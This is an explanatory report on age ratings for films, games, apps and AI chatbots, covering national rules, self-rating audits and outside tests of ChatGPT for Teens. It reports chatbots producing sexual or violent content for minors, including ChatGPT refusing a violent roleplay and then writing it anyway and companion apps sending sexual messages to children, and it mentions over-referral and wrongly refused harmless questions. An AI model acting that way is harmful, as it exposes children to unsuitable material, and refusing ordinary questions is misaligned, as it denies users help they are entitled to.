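Leenders and Eliashberg estimated how many years each kind of content added to a film's minimum age, averaged over nine countries. Violence added 3.0 years, gore 2.6 and sex 1.7. The estimates for drugs (1.5), nudity (1.3) and language (0.8) were not statistically significant. These averages can hide differences between countries, since one might add four years for sex and another none. They also took each film's content from its American rating descriptor, so they missed any violence too mild to have justified that rating.

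The reasons behind national preferences are harder to establish. Leenders and Eliashberg found stricter ratings in countries that scored high on individualism, and milder ones in countries that scored high on avoiding uncertainty. By their estimate, the difference in uncertainty avoidance alone makes Spain's minimum age about two and a half years lower than Britain's. But they used six facts about each country to explain differences among only nine countries, so many other explanations would fit equally well. They also started with two opposite hypotheses about culture, so almost any clear result would have supported one of them. For Spain, they suggest a simpler reason, which is that the country lived under heavy censorship until 1975 and most Spaniards have opposed censorship since.

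### One questionnaire, many ratings

The International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which several boards set up in 2013, lets countries keep these differences without making developers apply to every board. A developer who puts a game or app on a participating store, such as Google Play, fills in one questionnaire about its content and interactive features. IARC's software then applies each board's rules to the same answers and produces separate ratings, including an ESRB rating for North America, a PEGI rating for most of Europe and a German rating. Countries without a participating board get a generic rating. The boards have to agree on the questions but can still disagree about what a 12-year-old should see. All the ratings depend on the developer answering accurately.

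Rating boards have very different rules for paid random items. The ESRB labels a game that sells them but doesn't change its age category, while PEGI's new criteria rate the game 16 by default. Brazil's official rating guide, the justice ministry's *Guia Prático de Audiovisual, Aplicativos e RPG* (2025), rates such items 18. But if players can see what they will get before they pay, Brazil treats the item as an ordinary online purchase, for which the minimum rating is 14. Boards that share a questionnaire could not apply that rule if the only question were whether a game sells random items. The questionnaire has to cover every distinction that any of the boards makes, so it grows longer as more boards join.

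### Scoring an AI's output once

An AI company could use the same design for its tiers. Suppose a chatbot writes a story in which a gambler wins at poker, argues with a cheat and shoots him in the arm. A classifier scores the story from 0 to 4 for each of four kinds of content. Two invented countries each set maximum scores for ages 13 and 16, and restrict anything above the age-16 limit to adults.

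| Content | Story's score | Country A, 13+ | Country A, 16+ | Country B, 13+ | Country B, 16+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Sex | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Drugs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gambling | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

In Country A, the shooting is too strong for the 13+ tier, but every score is within the limits for 16, so a 17-year-old can have the story. In Country B, the gambling exceeds even the limit for 16, so only adults can have it.

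The chatbot can also use the table to decide what to change. Without the shooting, the story would fit Country A's 13+ tier but would still be for adults in Country B. Without the poker, it would fit Country B's 13+ tier but would stay at 16 in Country A. Film distributors also cut films for particular markets, but a chatbot could rewrite the story in seconds.

This design separates two questions that boards often mix together. Labellers anywhere can help decide whether the poker scene deserves a 3, because that is a question about the story. Each country then decides whether a 16-year-old may read a scene that scores 3. If Country B changes its rule, the company edits one number without retraining anything. Outsiders can also compare the two tables directly, which is much easier than working out national differences from a thousand film ratings.

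### What the scores leave out

A shared classifier's mistakes affect every country, and it may work better in some languages than in others. Suppose it catches 90 of every 100 replies above the gambling limit in English but only 70 in Portuguese. An English-speaking country and a Portuguese-speaking country with identical limits would then have very different tiers, because the classifier would miss three times as many of these replies in Portuguese. The company would need a reference set written by native speakers in each language, because translated examples would leave out local slang.

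Context is also hard to fit into four numbers. Brazil's guide describes one murder with a gun in eight ways. In the mildest, the camera cuts away when the gun fires and the audience hears a body fall. In the most severe, the wound fills the screen and the killer and victim are both 12. A good violence score could reflect how much the audience sees, but the guide also treats children's involvement as an aggravating factor, and an educational purpose or criticism of the act as a mitigating one. Another country might ignore all of these, so the classifier would have to record them separately and let each country decide whether they count.

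The guide also rejects the idea that similar content entitles two works to the same rating, because each may have its own aggravating and mitigating factors. A scores-and-tables system, by contrast, has to put two replies with identical scores in the same tier. Anyone who thinks they belong in different tiers has to name the factor that the scores omit.

Even the scores can contain a national judgement. Brazil forbids its raters to treat similar content differently because of the characters' sexual orientation, so a kiss between two boys must count the same as one between a boy and a girl. A government that disagreed could ask the company to give the boys' kiss a higher score for sexual content. If the company complied, that government's opinion would affect the scores every other country uses.

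A more practical problem is deciding which country's limits apply to travellers. If a 17-year-old from Country A visits Country B halfway through the poker story, applying Country B's limits would respect local law but could end the story in the middle of a chapter. She could also easily evade those limits with software that hides her location. Applying Country A's limits would be more consistent, but she could then show a friend in Country B content that the friend's own account blocks.

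### When child protection becomes political

Governments can also present political restrictions as protection for children. Russia's 2013 law against "propaganda" for "non-traditional" relationships was officially about protecting minors. In the invented tables, a government could not openly block criticism of itself, because there is no column for it. But it could set the violence limit for teenagers at 0, which would also block an account of police beating protesters, or ask for a new column called "social disorder". The company should publish each country's table, the date of every change and the government's stated reason.

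Two Brazilian decisions in November 2026 show why the reasons behind a rating matter. *Governo volta atrás e retira classificação indicativa de desenhos bíblicos após pressão* (Nascimento, 2026) reports that the justice ministry had rated Bible cartoons from the television network Record as unsuitable for under-12s, then restored their all-ages rating under pressure from the opposition. The ministry explained that broadcasting Bible stories is a form of cultural expression, according to *Governo recua e restabelece classificação de desenhos bíblicos* (Feitosa, 2026). *Governo reclassifica Alice no País das Maravilhas e cita cena de Lagarta* (Macia, 2026) reports that, later that month, the official who had raised the cartoons' rating also moved *Alice in Wonderland* from 10 to 12 because of violence and the caterpillar's hookah.

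The guide lists cultural context as a mitigating factor, so the ministry may have corrected a mistake. But the guide also forbids rating similar content differently because of religious or cultural differences. People can't tell from the result whether the ministry applied its criteria properly the second time or gave in to politicians. If it had published scores for the cartoons, people could at least compare them with the scores of a fantasy series with similar battles.

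### Australia: a film category as the line for chatbots

Australia has applied its existing adult film and game categories to AI. Its nine Age-Restricted Material Codes cover services from search engines to AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or partner). Three, including the one for search engines, took effect on 27 December 2025, and the other six on 9 March 2026. According to *Age-Restricted Material Codes*, a factsheet from the online safety regulator eSafety, the codes concern pornography, high-impact violence, and material that instructs people in self-harm or disordered eating. The national classification scheme already restricts such material to adults, as R18+ or X18+.

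Technology companies wrote the codes, but eSafety could register only those that gave the community appropriate safeguards. eSafety now enforces them, and a company that disobeys a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. Some duties started later. Search engines had until 27 June 2026 to put certain age checks in place, and app stores had until 9 September for some of theirs.

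The codes sort AI companion features into three risk tiers, which are not content tiers. As with the other services, companies have the strongest duties for the highest-risk features. A company must check users' ages if its chatbot can generate age-restricted material without appropriate safeguards. It seems the company can comply either by stopping the chatbot from producing such material or by keeping children out. The company may choose how to check ages and does not have to ask for government ID. Chatbots that can generate sexually explicit material were among eSafety's first enforcement priorities for 2026.

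Using R18+ as the reference meant Australia didn't have to invent a new standard, and the scheme already has many decided cases. But R18+ sets only one age threshold, at 18, so it gives companies no guidance on how to treat a 13-year-old differently from a 17-year-old. It also does little about emotional dependence on an AI companion, which can develop without anything close to R18+ material.

### Brazil: rating what an app does

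Brazil's justice ministry changed its rating criteria in an ordinance adopted on 15 October 2025, and the rules for internet applications took effect on 17 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil Ministry of Justice adopted ordinance on content classification system*. Ratings had previously considered sex, nudity, drugs and violence. The justice minister, Ricardo Lewandowski, told Itabira Online that they would now also cover contact with unknown adults, unauthorised purchases and potentially dangerous interactions with AI agents. The ministry also added a rating category at age 6.

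The guide's criteria for AI depend on what the system can do.

| Not recommended under | AI feature |
|---|---|
| 6 | Supervised, pre-programmed answers for teaching, such as marking a sum |
| 10 | An educational assistant that holds a conversation and adapts to the child, without advertising, purchases or location sharing |
| 14 | Open prompts that generate new text, images, audio or video suitable for that age |
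| 18 | Tools that can produce sexual, violent, discriminatory or illegal material, or interactions that users could mistake for treatment by a doctor or therapist |

A general chatbot would therefore start at 14, a year above the minimum for OpenAI's teen tier. The Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública can raise that rating if the system is capable of generating content for older users. Read literally, this rule could put almost every general chatbot at 18, because a determined user can usually get one to produce forbidden content. The guide does not specify how often a chatbot must produce such content before it counts as capable. Safety features count as mitigating factors only if they are on by default and the company supplies evidence, such as tests and audits, that they work.

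The guide does not clearly cover AI romantic companions that never become sexually explicit. It gives an 18 to features for starting romantic or sexual relationships, but describes these as connecting one user with another. The government has pursued romantic companion apps in another way. Franco (2026), in *Governo mira 13 apps de 'namorados de IA' por riscos a menores*, reports that it targeted 13 of them, including Character.AI and Replika, after an analysis found weak age checks, sexualised content and problems with data collection.

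The ministry has already used its new powers on social media. *Oito redes redefiniram idades* (2026) lists eight services with higher ratings in March.

| Service | Old rating | New rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quora | 12 | 18 |
| TikTok, Kwai | 14 | 16 |
| LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat | 12 | 16 |
| WhatsApp, Messenger | 12 | 14 |

LinkedIn is a network for professional contacts, so its 16 rating probably comes from the guide's criteria for interactivity rather than from violence or sex. Those criteria give a 16 to endless scrolling and to recommendations based on a user's behaviour.

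The ministry later raised YouTube's rating from 14 to 16, partly because of AI-generated cartoons. Agenda do Poder's *Government raises YouTube rating after warning about sensitive content* quotes the ministry's technical note on "fruit soap operas", in which cute fruits and vegetables act out stories of domestic violence, rape and murder. The same report gives WhatsApp's rating as 16, so either the ministry raised it again after March or one of the two reports is wrong.

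None of these services is a chatbot, and it is unclear whether the ministry has officially rated one. Under Brazilian rules, providers of digital apps rate their own products, so a chatbot can carry an age rating that no official has examined, although the ministry monitors the ratings and can change them.

Brazil's ratings now also carry more legal weight. The guide presents them as information for parents and says the ministry cannot ban a work or order cuts. But a 2025 law on children's safety online, known as the Digital ECA, requires age checks on restricted services and allows fines of up to R$50 million. The Governo do Brasil's decree on the law defines unsuitable content, products and services partly by their official rating. Data Privacy Brasil's *Análise dos atos normativos de implementação do ECA Digital* (2026) adds that the decree extends ratings to purchases, features that encourage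 excessive use and potentially manipulative practices, so the state now regulates how companies design their services. A mistaken rating could therefore affect a company's legal duties as well as mislead parents.

### One standard or many?

The case for a global standard is strongest where the danger is physical. A starvation diet plan is as harmful to a girl in Stockholm as to one in São Paulo, and no national tradition justifies letting a chatbot write it for either of them. A single standard would also be cheaper for small developers, let researchers compare products across countries, and make it easier for a company to refuse a government that wanted a special rule for its critics.

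Brazil's guide argues on grounds of sovereignty that a state may rate something 16 even if other countries allow it for all ages, both to protect its children and to prevent countries with different values from imposing their criteria. The concern is reasonable for chatbots because most of the leading companies are American, so a global standard might well copy American priorities. These are unusually strict about swearing and lenient about violence, even compared with other English-speaking countries.

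A shared rule can come from a company as well as a treaty. TecStudio's *Apple vai exigir classificação 18+ para apps de namoro e IA romântica* (2026) reports that Apple will require an 18+ rating in its App Store for dating apps and for AI apps with romantic or sexual content. That would include the AI boyfriends that Brazil's guide doesn't cover. But parents in Brazil or Sweden who think 16 would be enough can't vote to change Apple's rule.

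A company might satisfy every country by using the strictest limit that any of them sets for each kind of content. With the two invented tables, this would set the 13+ limit at 1 for all four kinds. A 13-year-old in Country B would lose the adventure stories that her country accepts, and one in Country A would lose the poker, although neither country imposes both restrictions. With fifty countries, the tier would be even stricter.

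A better arrangement would set a common minimum standard for content that could directly lead to serious injury, such as instructions for self-harm, and let countries set their own limits for swearing, nudity and most fictional violence. Gambling and romantic companions are harder to place in either group. Countries disagree about them partly because their values differ and partly because researchers do not yet know how much harm gambling and romantic companions cause. Local limits make sense for now, and if countries publish them, researchers can compare how teenagers fare under each.

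## What happens when producers rate their own products?

National rules can sort apps correctly only if developers describe their apps accurately. Under self-rating, the company selling the product provides that description, and it often earns more from a lower age category. Audits have found many errors, although most seem to come from outdated answers rather than lies.

### Why boards stopped viewing everything

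In *Beneath the label*, Xiao (2023) counted 31,636 entries in the ESRB's public list of ratings, which goes back to the 1990s. Apple says it kept more than 150,000 apps with safety issues out of its store in one year. CARA's panel watches about three films a day, or about 750 in a working year. At that pace, 200 panels of five raters would need a year to examine just the apps Apple kept out, and many of those apps would have changed before the raters finished.

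Streaming caused a similar problem, because a service can add a whole season overnight. In response, boards let producers describe their own works and check some of the results. The Dutch film and television system, Kijkwijzer, has worked this way since 2001.

On Google Play, developers fill out IARC's shared questionnaire, and their answers immediately produce the regional ratings. The strategy game *Guns of Glory*, for example, got an E10+ in the United States and a 7 in Denmark, with the same label about random purchases in both. The store usually publishes the ratings before anyone at a board has played the game.

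The boards monitor some of the ratings after publication, and parents, players and rival companies can complain about any of them. If a rating is wrong, the store corrects it. Google also warns developers that it may suspend or remove an app if they misrepresent its content.

### The loot-box audits

Loot boxes are a good test of self-rating because a game either sells random items for money or it doesn't. In April 2020 the ESRB and PEGI announced a label for such games, "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)", and IARC brought it to Google Play in February 2022.

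Xiao took a random sample of 100 Google Play games in which earlier studies had found loot boxes. In January 2023, only 29 carried a loot box label. He played each of the other 71 for up to an hour and found loot boxes in every one. The sample came from high-earning games, so the 71% may not apply to obscure ones. It also measures only missing loot box labels, not how often developers misreport violence or sex.

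IARC replied that games rated before February 2022 did not need the label, but admitted that three games should have had it. Xiao then easily found 11 unlabelled games released after that date, including *Diablo Immortal*, which its publisher had kept out of Belgium and the Netherlands because of gambling rules. IARC said developers had submitted many of the 11 for rating before the label existed. Outsiders cannot check those submission dates, and a parent looking at the store page would not know that the date mattered.

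The errors were easy to fix once someone reported them. Xiao had sent IARC a list of 84 games, including some from outside his sample. IARC disputed five and agreed to label the other 79, and 77 had the label by 5 February. For the last two, IARC had corrected the North American versions but overlooked those sold elsewhere.

Xiao also compared the labels that the ESRB and PEGI gave to games submitted to them directly, where people review what the publisher declares. Both boards had rated 66 games that at least one of them labelled. They agreed on 26 and differed on 40, for these reasons:

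| Reason for the difference | Games |
|---|---|
| One board had rated the game before the label existed and had not updated it | 30 |
| The game probably had no loot boxes | 4 |
| The publisher had blocked the loot boxes in Europe | 1 |
| One board had a fair chance to add the label and failed to | 5 |

The boards differed on 61% of the games, but on only 5 of 31 (16%) once Xiao excluded the first three groups. The true failure rate could be higher, because the comparison leaves out any game that both boards missed.

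One of the five was *Genshin Impact*, one of the world's most popular games, in which players pay for a random chance to get new characters. Its developer had not given the ESRB the relevant information. The board tested the game after release but focused on content that could affect the age category or a content descriptor, and the label was missing for more than two years. On Google Play, where the rating came from the questionnaire, the game carried the label. Human review is therefore not always more accurate than self-rating, especially when reviewers are looking for something else.

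The ESRB told Xiao that nobody had ever complained to it about inaccurate labelling. But few parents would notice that a label they had never heard of was missing, though they can easily notice an unexpected swear word. PEGI may test a version of a game that is not connected to the publisher's servers. The in-game shop may then not show the loot boxes it will later sell, so PEGI has to rely on the publisher's answers.

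### Netflix's ratings in Australia

Self-rating seems to have worked better for Netflix. Australia allows approved classification tools, which are questionnaires or programs that apply the national criteria to a work's content. Australian Classification says either a person or an AI may use one. According to Australia's Department of Infrastructure, the government piloted Netflix's tool from December 2016 to May 2018 and then approved it for continuing use. Australia has also approved tools from IARC, Amazon and a company called Spherex.

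Australian Classification's *Monitoring program for the Netflix Classification Tool* (2019) judged accuracy by whether the tool's ratings and advice were "broadly consistent" with community standards and the Classification Board's own decisions. The tool also had to recognise material that Australia refuses to classify. Australian Classification announced that the tool met the performance measures.

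In a later submission to the government, Netflix said the Board's most recent review had found only one title that was not broadly consistent. The Board lowered that title by one category, so Netflix had been too strict. The strength of this evidence depends on how many titles the Board checked. One error in 20 titles would be compatible with a true error rate as high as 25%, while one in 200 would put it below 3%. Netflix also said that fewer than 1% of the tool's decisions drew complaints, but the ESRB's experience with loot boxes shows that a lack of complaints can be weak evidence that ratings are sound.

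Netflix has less reason to understate a rating than most game developers. Its subscribers have already paid, so a stricter category on one series loses it little revenue. It also knows that the Board reviews its ratings regularly. A regulator could also review each of the leading AI companies regularly, because they are few and large. But chatbots, unlike most Netflix series, change after they are rated.

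### Apple's questions about chatbots

In July 2025 Apple replaced the 12+ and 17+ categories in its own rating system with 13+, 16+ and 18+, and re-rated existing apps using developers' earlier answers, as MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls App Store Age Ratings* (2025) reported. Developers had until 31 January 2026 to answer new questions or lose the ability to submit updates. According to PPC Land's *Apple updates App Store age ratings system with granular controls*, Apple told them to include AI assistants and chatbots when declaring how often sensitive content appears in an app.

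Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* assigns a 13+ rating to infrequent sexual content and an 18+ rating to frequent sexual content. Apple doesn't allow apps with explicit sexual content in the store, however rare that content is. It gives examples of each kind of content but no number that separates infrequent from frequent.

This is a serious problem for a chatbot, because its users see very different content. If 2% of its conversations are romantic roleplay and half of those become sexual, sexual content appears in 1% of all conversations. A developer could honestly call that infrequent, even though a teenager who uses the chatbot as an AI boyfriend would see sexual content in about half of those conversations.

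Apple has since dealt with part of this problem. Its 18+ rule for romantic AI apps covers any lasting character that engages a user in sexual or romantic exchanges, "whether scripted or generated", no matter how often they occur. Apple began asking developers about such companions on 16 November 2026 and requires an answer for every app by 12 January 2027, according to a notice published alongside Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*.

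### Store ratings and makers' own age limits

A chatbot's store rating and its maker's minimum age can be years apart.

| Chatbot | Apple's store | Google Play | Maker's own minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13+ (June 2026) | Not compared | 13 |
| Claude | 18+ (June 2026) | Teen (June 2026) | 18 |
| Grok | 13+ (January 2026) | Teen (January 2026) | 13, with a parent's consent |

Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, but Common Sense Media (2026) noted that users only have to state their age. Google Play listed *Claude by Anthropic* with a Teen rating, which the ESRB uses for ages 13 and up. Google explains that its content ratings describe how mature an app's content is, not whether the app is designed for a particular age. A parent who relied on the rating could easily install Claude for a 14-year-old, who is too young to use it under Anthropic's rules.

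Apple's *Set an app age rating* avoids this mismatch by requiring developers to raise an app's rating if the app's own terms set a higher minimum age than the questionnaire produces. This rule probably explains Claude's 18+ rating, because all the content Anthropic declared to the App Store was infrequent and would have led only to a 13+.

Google's Gemini has the opposite mismatch. The content Google declared to Apple's App Store requires a rating of at least 13+, but Google lets parents turn Gemini on for children under 13 with supervised accounts. Both the rating and the policy can be reasonable if the supervised version is milder, but a single rating for the whole app cannot show that.

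The *ChatGPT* listing in Apple's App Store gives the app's rating as "13+ with content restrictions". It adds that some content may deserve a higher rating, but that the developer manages access to it through controls in the app. Apple's 13+ rating therefore depends on OpenAI's teen tier and age gate working as intended.

Grok shows how far a developer's declaration can lag behind its product. In August 2025 its listing in Apple's App Store was rated 12+ and declared mild suggestive themes but no sexual content. 9to5Mac reported that the journalist Casey Newton tested Ani, one of Grok's animated companions, and found that it would describe bondage scenes. The rating had risen to 13+ by January 2026, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), and eSafety notes that users aged 13 to 17 need a parent's consent. In May the App Store listing declared infrequent sexual content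 while advertising Valentine, a "romantic male" companion. If xAI still offers these characters, Apple's new question should move the app to 18+.

The two stores can also respond differently to the same evidence. On 25 November 2026, Apple removed Talkie, a companion app with 11 million monthly users, after reports that its characters had sent sexual messages to children, according to *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026). *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (AppleInsider, 2026) reported that Apple gave sexual content as its reason. Three days later, the US version of Google Play still rated the app Teen, according to *Apple Pulls Talkie From the App Store* (Kowalski, 2026).

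### How large must a fine be?

A developer who would gain $50,000 by hiding something has to weigh that against the chance of a fine. If a board checks 2% of products at random and always finds the lie, the expected cost of lying is 2% of the fine. The fine must therefore exceed $2.5 million to deter the lie by itself:

0.02 × fine > $50,000, so fine > $2,500,000

The boards' fines are well below that. The ESRB's maximum is $1 million, which would deter only gains below $20,000 if the board checked 2% of products. To deter a gain of $50,000, it would have to check more than 5%. PEGI's maximum is €500,000, so it would have to check more than 10% to deter a gain of €50,000. Xiao reported the missing labels to both boards but did not learn whether they would fine anyone.

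The calculation also assumes that a check always works, but the ESRB checked *Genshin Impact* and missed the loot boxes. If checks find only half of all lies, the necessary fine doubles to $5 million.

PEGI has recently given publishers a stronger incentive not to declare loot boxes. At the time of Xiao's audit, declaring them added a label but did not change the age category. PEGI now rates games with loot boxes 16 by default, so declaring them can raise a football game's rating from 3 to 16.

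Removal from a store can be a stronger threat than a fine. For an app with $3 million of future profit at stake, a 2% chance of removal costs $60,000 on average, more than the $50,000 gain. For an app with $100,000 at stake, it costs only $2,000. Apple can also expel the developer, and says it closed more than 193,000 accounts for fraud and abuse in one year. But Apple takes a commission on many apps' sales, so it can lose money by removing a successful app.

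Boards can get more from the same number of checks by checking the highest-earning products more often. With 10,000 products and 200 checks, a board could check all of the 100 highest earners and choose another 100 at random from the remaining 9,900. Every high earner would be checked, so a $1 million fine would deter lying for any gain below $1 million. The others would have about a 1% chance of being checked, but they also have less to gain by lying. If a small developer would make $5,000 by lying, a fine of just over $495,000 would be enough to deter it, and the ESRB can already impose a fine that large.

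Legal requirements may also help. Xiao and colleagues had earlier checked whether popular iPhone games with loot boxes disclosed the odds of winning each item. In mainland China, where the law required disclosure, 95.6% did, compared with 64% in the UK, where only Apple's rules required it. The two markets differ in many other ways, so the law may not explain the whole gap.

A large penalty does little to deter a company from underrating its product if the company can avoid it by correcting the rating once a regulator complains. Under Australia's codes, for example, a company could understate what its chatbot produces, then avoid the penalty for disobedience by complying when eSafety directs it to. A penalty for the false declaration itself would remove this option.

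Even with fines, developers can make honest mistakes or forget to update an old form. PEGI writes to publishers twice a year inviting them to add the loot-box label to older games, and Xiao found that this had worked well for most of the well-known ones. The ESRB refused to do the same.

### What an AI company should declare

The company that runs a content tier also rates it. OpenAI, for example, chooses most of the tests for its teen tier and decides whether the results are good enough to release the tier, without needing a board's approval.

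A game developer knows whether its game sells loot boxes, but an AI company can only test its chatbot and report how often forbidden content appeared. The table uses invented figures to compare the kind of answer a store accepts with a more useful one.

| Subject | Store-style answer | More useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Infrequent | Forbidden in the teen tier. Testers obtained it in 3 of 1,600 short conversations and 14 of 400 long ones |
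| Dieting | Contains health topics | Unsafe advice in 12 of 500 tests. Wrongly refused 40 of 500 harmless questions about food and sport |
| Companions | None | The chatbot declines to play a partner. It remembers past conversations, and users cannot create characters |
| Age controls | Yes | In a trial, the age gate put 60 of 1,000 teenagers in the adult tier |

Parents would learn from the first row that sexual content was nearly 20 times as common in long conversations as in short ones, which they couldn't learn from the word "infrequent". The company should also state which version and languages it tested, who chose the requests, and what it counted as a failure. A named executive should sign the declaration, so a regulator knows whom to question if it is false.

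Products that let users create characters also need a rule for who is responsible for those characters. IARC refused to add the loot-box label to *Roblox* and *Minecraft*, where users supply much of the content, including loot boxes. An AI company that took the same position could leave its most popular characters out of the declaration. It should instead test a sample of user-made characters, weighted by how many teenagers use each one.

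### When a model update needs a new declaration

Apple requires its new declarations when a developer submits an app update or edits the questionnaire. But a company can usually replace a chatbot's model on its own servers without sending Apple anything. Apple forbids developers to misrepresent an app during review and change it afterwards. That rule would cover a hidden image generator that removes people's clothes, but it is less clear whether it would cover a new model that gives slightly more flirtatious replies.

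Requiring a new declaration for every small change would make the important ones hard to find. Xiao suggests that game publishers answer the questionnaire again every year or after a major content update. For an AI tier, developers could file a new declaration only when a change might alter any of their declared answers.

| Change | Declaration |
|---|---|
| New model, looser policy, or a higher blocking threshold | Before release |
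| New memory, voice, image or companion feature | Before release |
| Stricter policy or urgent repair | Within two weeks of release |
| New menu design or other change that cannot affect replies | None, but keep a record |
| No significant change for a year | Full new declaration |

The company should rerun the tests for each new version instead of copying its old answers. The ESRB carried over old ratings when the publishers of *Apex Legends*, *Black Desert* and *Hunt: Showdown* submitted new editions or versions for other consoles, so the new versions also lacked the loot-box label. Old answers can also leave an outdated label in place, as when *Brawl Stars* still had the label on Google Play after its developer had removed the loot boxes.

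Under these rules, xAI would have had to test Ani and submit a new declaration before adding the character to an app that Apple rated 12+.

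## How can an outsider check that a tier works?

Parents have only the company's word until someone else runs the tests, however detailed the company's declaration is. An outsider needs to check whether the tier's replies match what the company promised and whether the age gate puts the right people in the tier.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ran outside checks of age gates at American cinemas and shops for more than a decade, long before chatbots.

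### Teenagers at the till

Between 2000 and 2012 the FTC repeatedly sent 13- to 16-year-olds, without a parent, to try to buy products meant for older customers: R-rated DVDs, tickets to R-rated films, music with a warning label for explicit content, and M-rated games. The FTC reported that in 2003 they visited 899 cinemas and shops in 39 states and noted whether anyone asked their age. The table shows how often they managed to buy each product, with the 2010 and 2012 figures taken from the FTC's last report.

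| Product | 2000 | 2003 | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket to an R-rated film | 46% | 36% | 33% | 24% |
| R-rated DVD | Not tested | 81% | 38% | 30% |
| Music with a warning label | 85% | 83% | 64% | 47% |
| M-rated game | 85% | 69% | 13% | 13% |

In 2000, game shops were nearly twice as likely to sell a teenager an M-rated game as cinemas were to sell one an R-rated ticket. By 2012, they were about half as likely. Most of that change came within a few years. Shops sold M-rated games to 42% of teenagers in one survey and 20% in the next, in 2008, according to Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games*. Cinemas still sold teenagers R-rated tickets 35% of the time that year, which the FTC (2008) did not consider a significant improvement on 2003.

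A trade association for entertainment retailers credited the industry's spending on enforcement. The ESRB credits its own twice-yearly undercover checks and the store policies that it enforces with a council of retailers. Both organizations had an interest in crediting enforcement, and the surveys had no comparison group of untested shops. But the results for individual chains support their explanation. In 2012 Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game, yet it sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of those who tried to buy them. Both products were meant for people aged 17 and over, so Target could evidently check ages when it chose to. The FTC also published results by chain, which gave each chain a reason to improve before the next visit.

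The surveys measured only whether a teenager could buy something alone in a shop. They did not measure whether he later got the game from a parent or an older friend, or how many young-looking adults the stricter shops turned away. An age gate can fail both by admitting minors and by refusing adults.

Outsiders could check AI age gates using most of the method behind undercover shop tests. They could send unannounced testers, repeat the same test for years and publish each company's results by name. But an undercover test of ChatGPT's age gate takes much longer, because ChatGPT may estimate a user's age from weeks of behaviour, while a shop assistant judges a face in a few seconds.

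### Before and after ChatGPT for Teens

On the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed Common Sense Media's questions: how well OpenAI detected teenagers who gave a false age, how long alerts took to reach parents, and how often the system failed to send them. Seven weeks later, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) answered some of these questions. It gave ChatGPT the worst of five ratings, "Unacceptable Risk", for everyone under 18, even though Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026).

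The Institute had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, so it could repeat the same prompts after the launch. It ran more than 4,000 prompts in all, about half before the launch and half after. The accounts had registered ages from 13 to 17, and some were linked to a parent's account.

The Institute wrote 390 mental health prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline, so nobody could change the standard after seeing ChatGPT's answers. A panel of four experts also judged the quality of the replies, with at least three of them reviewing each prompt.

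Several protections worked. ChatGPT refused the requests for explicit sexual or romantic roleplay before and after the launch. It generally did not provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food, and its advice on friendships, family conflict, coming out and puberty was mostly suitable for the user's age. The clinicians judged many of its crisis replies sound.

But the refusals depended heavily on wording. ChatGPT turned down open requests for romance but answered as a partner when a message only implied a relationship. In one violent roleplay, which OpenAI's teen rules forbid, it refused to take part and then wrote the scene in the first person anyway.

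Crisis referrals were the main failure. The table covers the 201 prompts that warranted one.

| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

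ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch, as the Institute reported in its summary, but it had missed 23% of them before the launch. The overall change is about six of the 201 prompts, which could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance. Luck alone would produce a difference that large about once in 40 times, according to a rough calculation that treats the prompts as independent.

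The averages also mask large changes in both directions. ChatGPT named a hotline in 63% of replies about depression before the launch and 3% after it. The rate fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, and rose from 4% to 58% for drug and alcohol use. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which warranted one. Making ChatGPT more likely to refer everyone would not fix this, because it was already referring many people who did not need it.

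Replies became about half as long but harder to read, rising from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade reading level on the matched mental-health prompts. ChatGPT also asked far less often whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Almost every reply to the crisis prompts contained a question before the launch, but only 13% did afterwards.

*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its own larger data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to under-18s over the period. Both findings could be true. More teenagers may have used ChatGPT, or more of them may have mentioned a crisis, so a higher total would not show that a larger share of those who needed a hotline saw one. OpenAI could settle this by publishing that share.

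### The alerts that did not arrive

OpenAI is supposed to alert parents with linked accounts when a teenager's conversation suggests a serious risk. To find out what triggers an alert, the Institute opened more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's. Testers then posed as four fictional teenagers in crisis, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation explicitly mentioned suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and none produced an alert.

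Alerts did arrive during the Institute's longer tests. One account triggered two alerts before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. A second account triggered two after the launch, both within an hour of testing on those subjects. The Institute concluded that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious any one conversation is.

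OpenAI replied that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it updated a help page to say so. The Institute checked its accounts and found that only some had been linked for longer than that. The delay may therefore explain many of the missing alerts, but it cannot easily explain all of them.

The Institute's explanation also has a gap. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of crisis conversations, but they had also been linked for weeks, so the test could not show which factor caused the alerts. A better test would link new accounts, leave them unused for a week and then hold one serious conversation on each. If alerts still failed to arrive, OpenAI could not attribute the failure to the delay in linking. In the meantime, a parent who links an account on the evening of a crisis needs to know that the alerts are not yet working.

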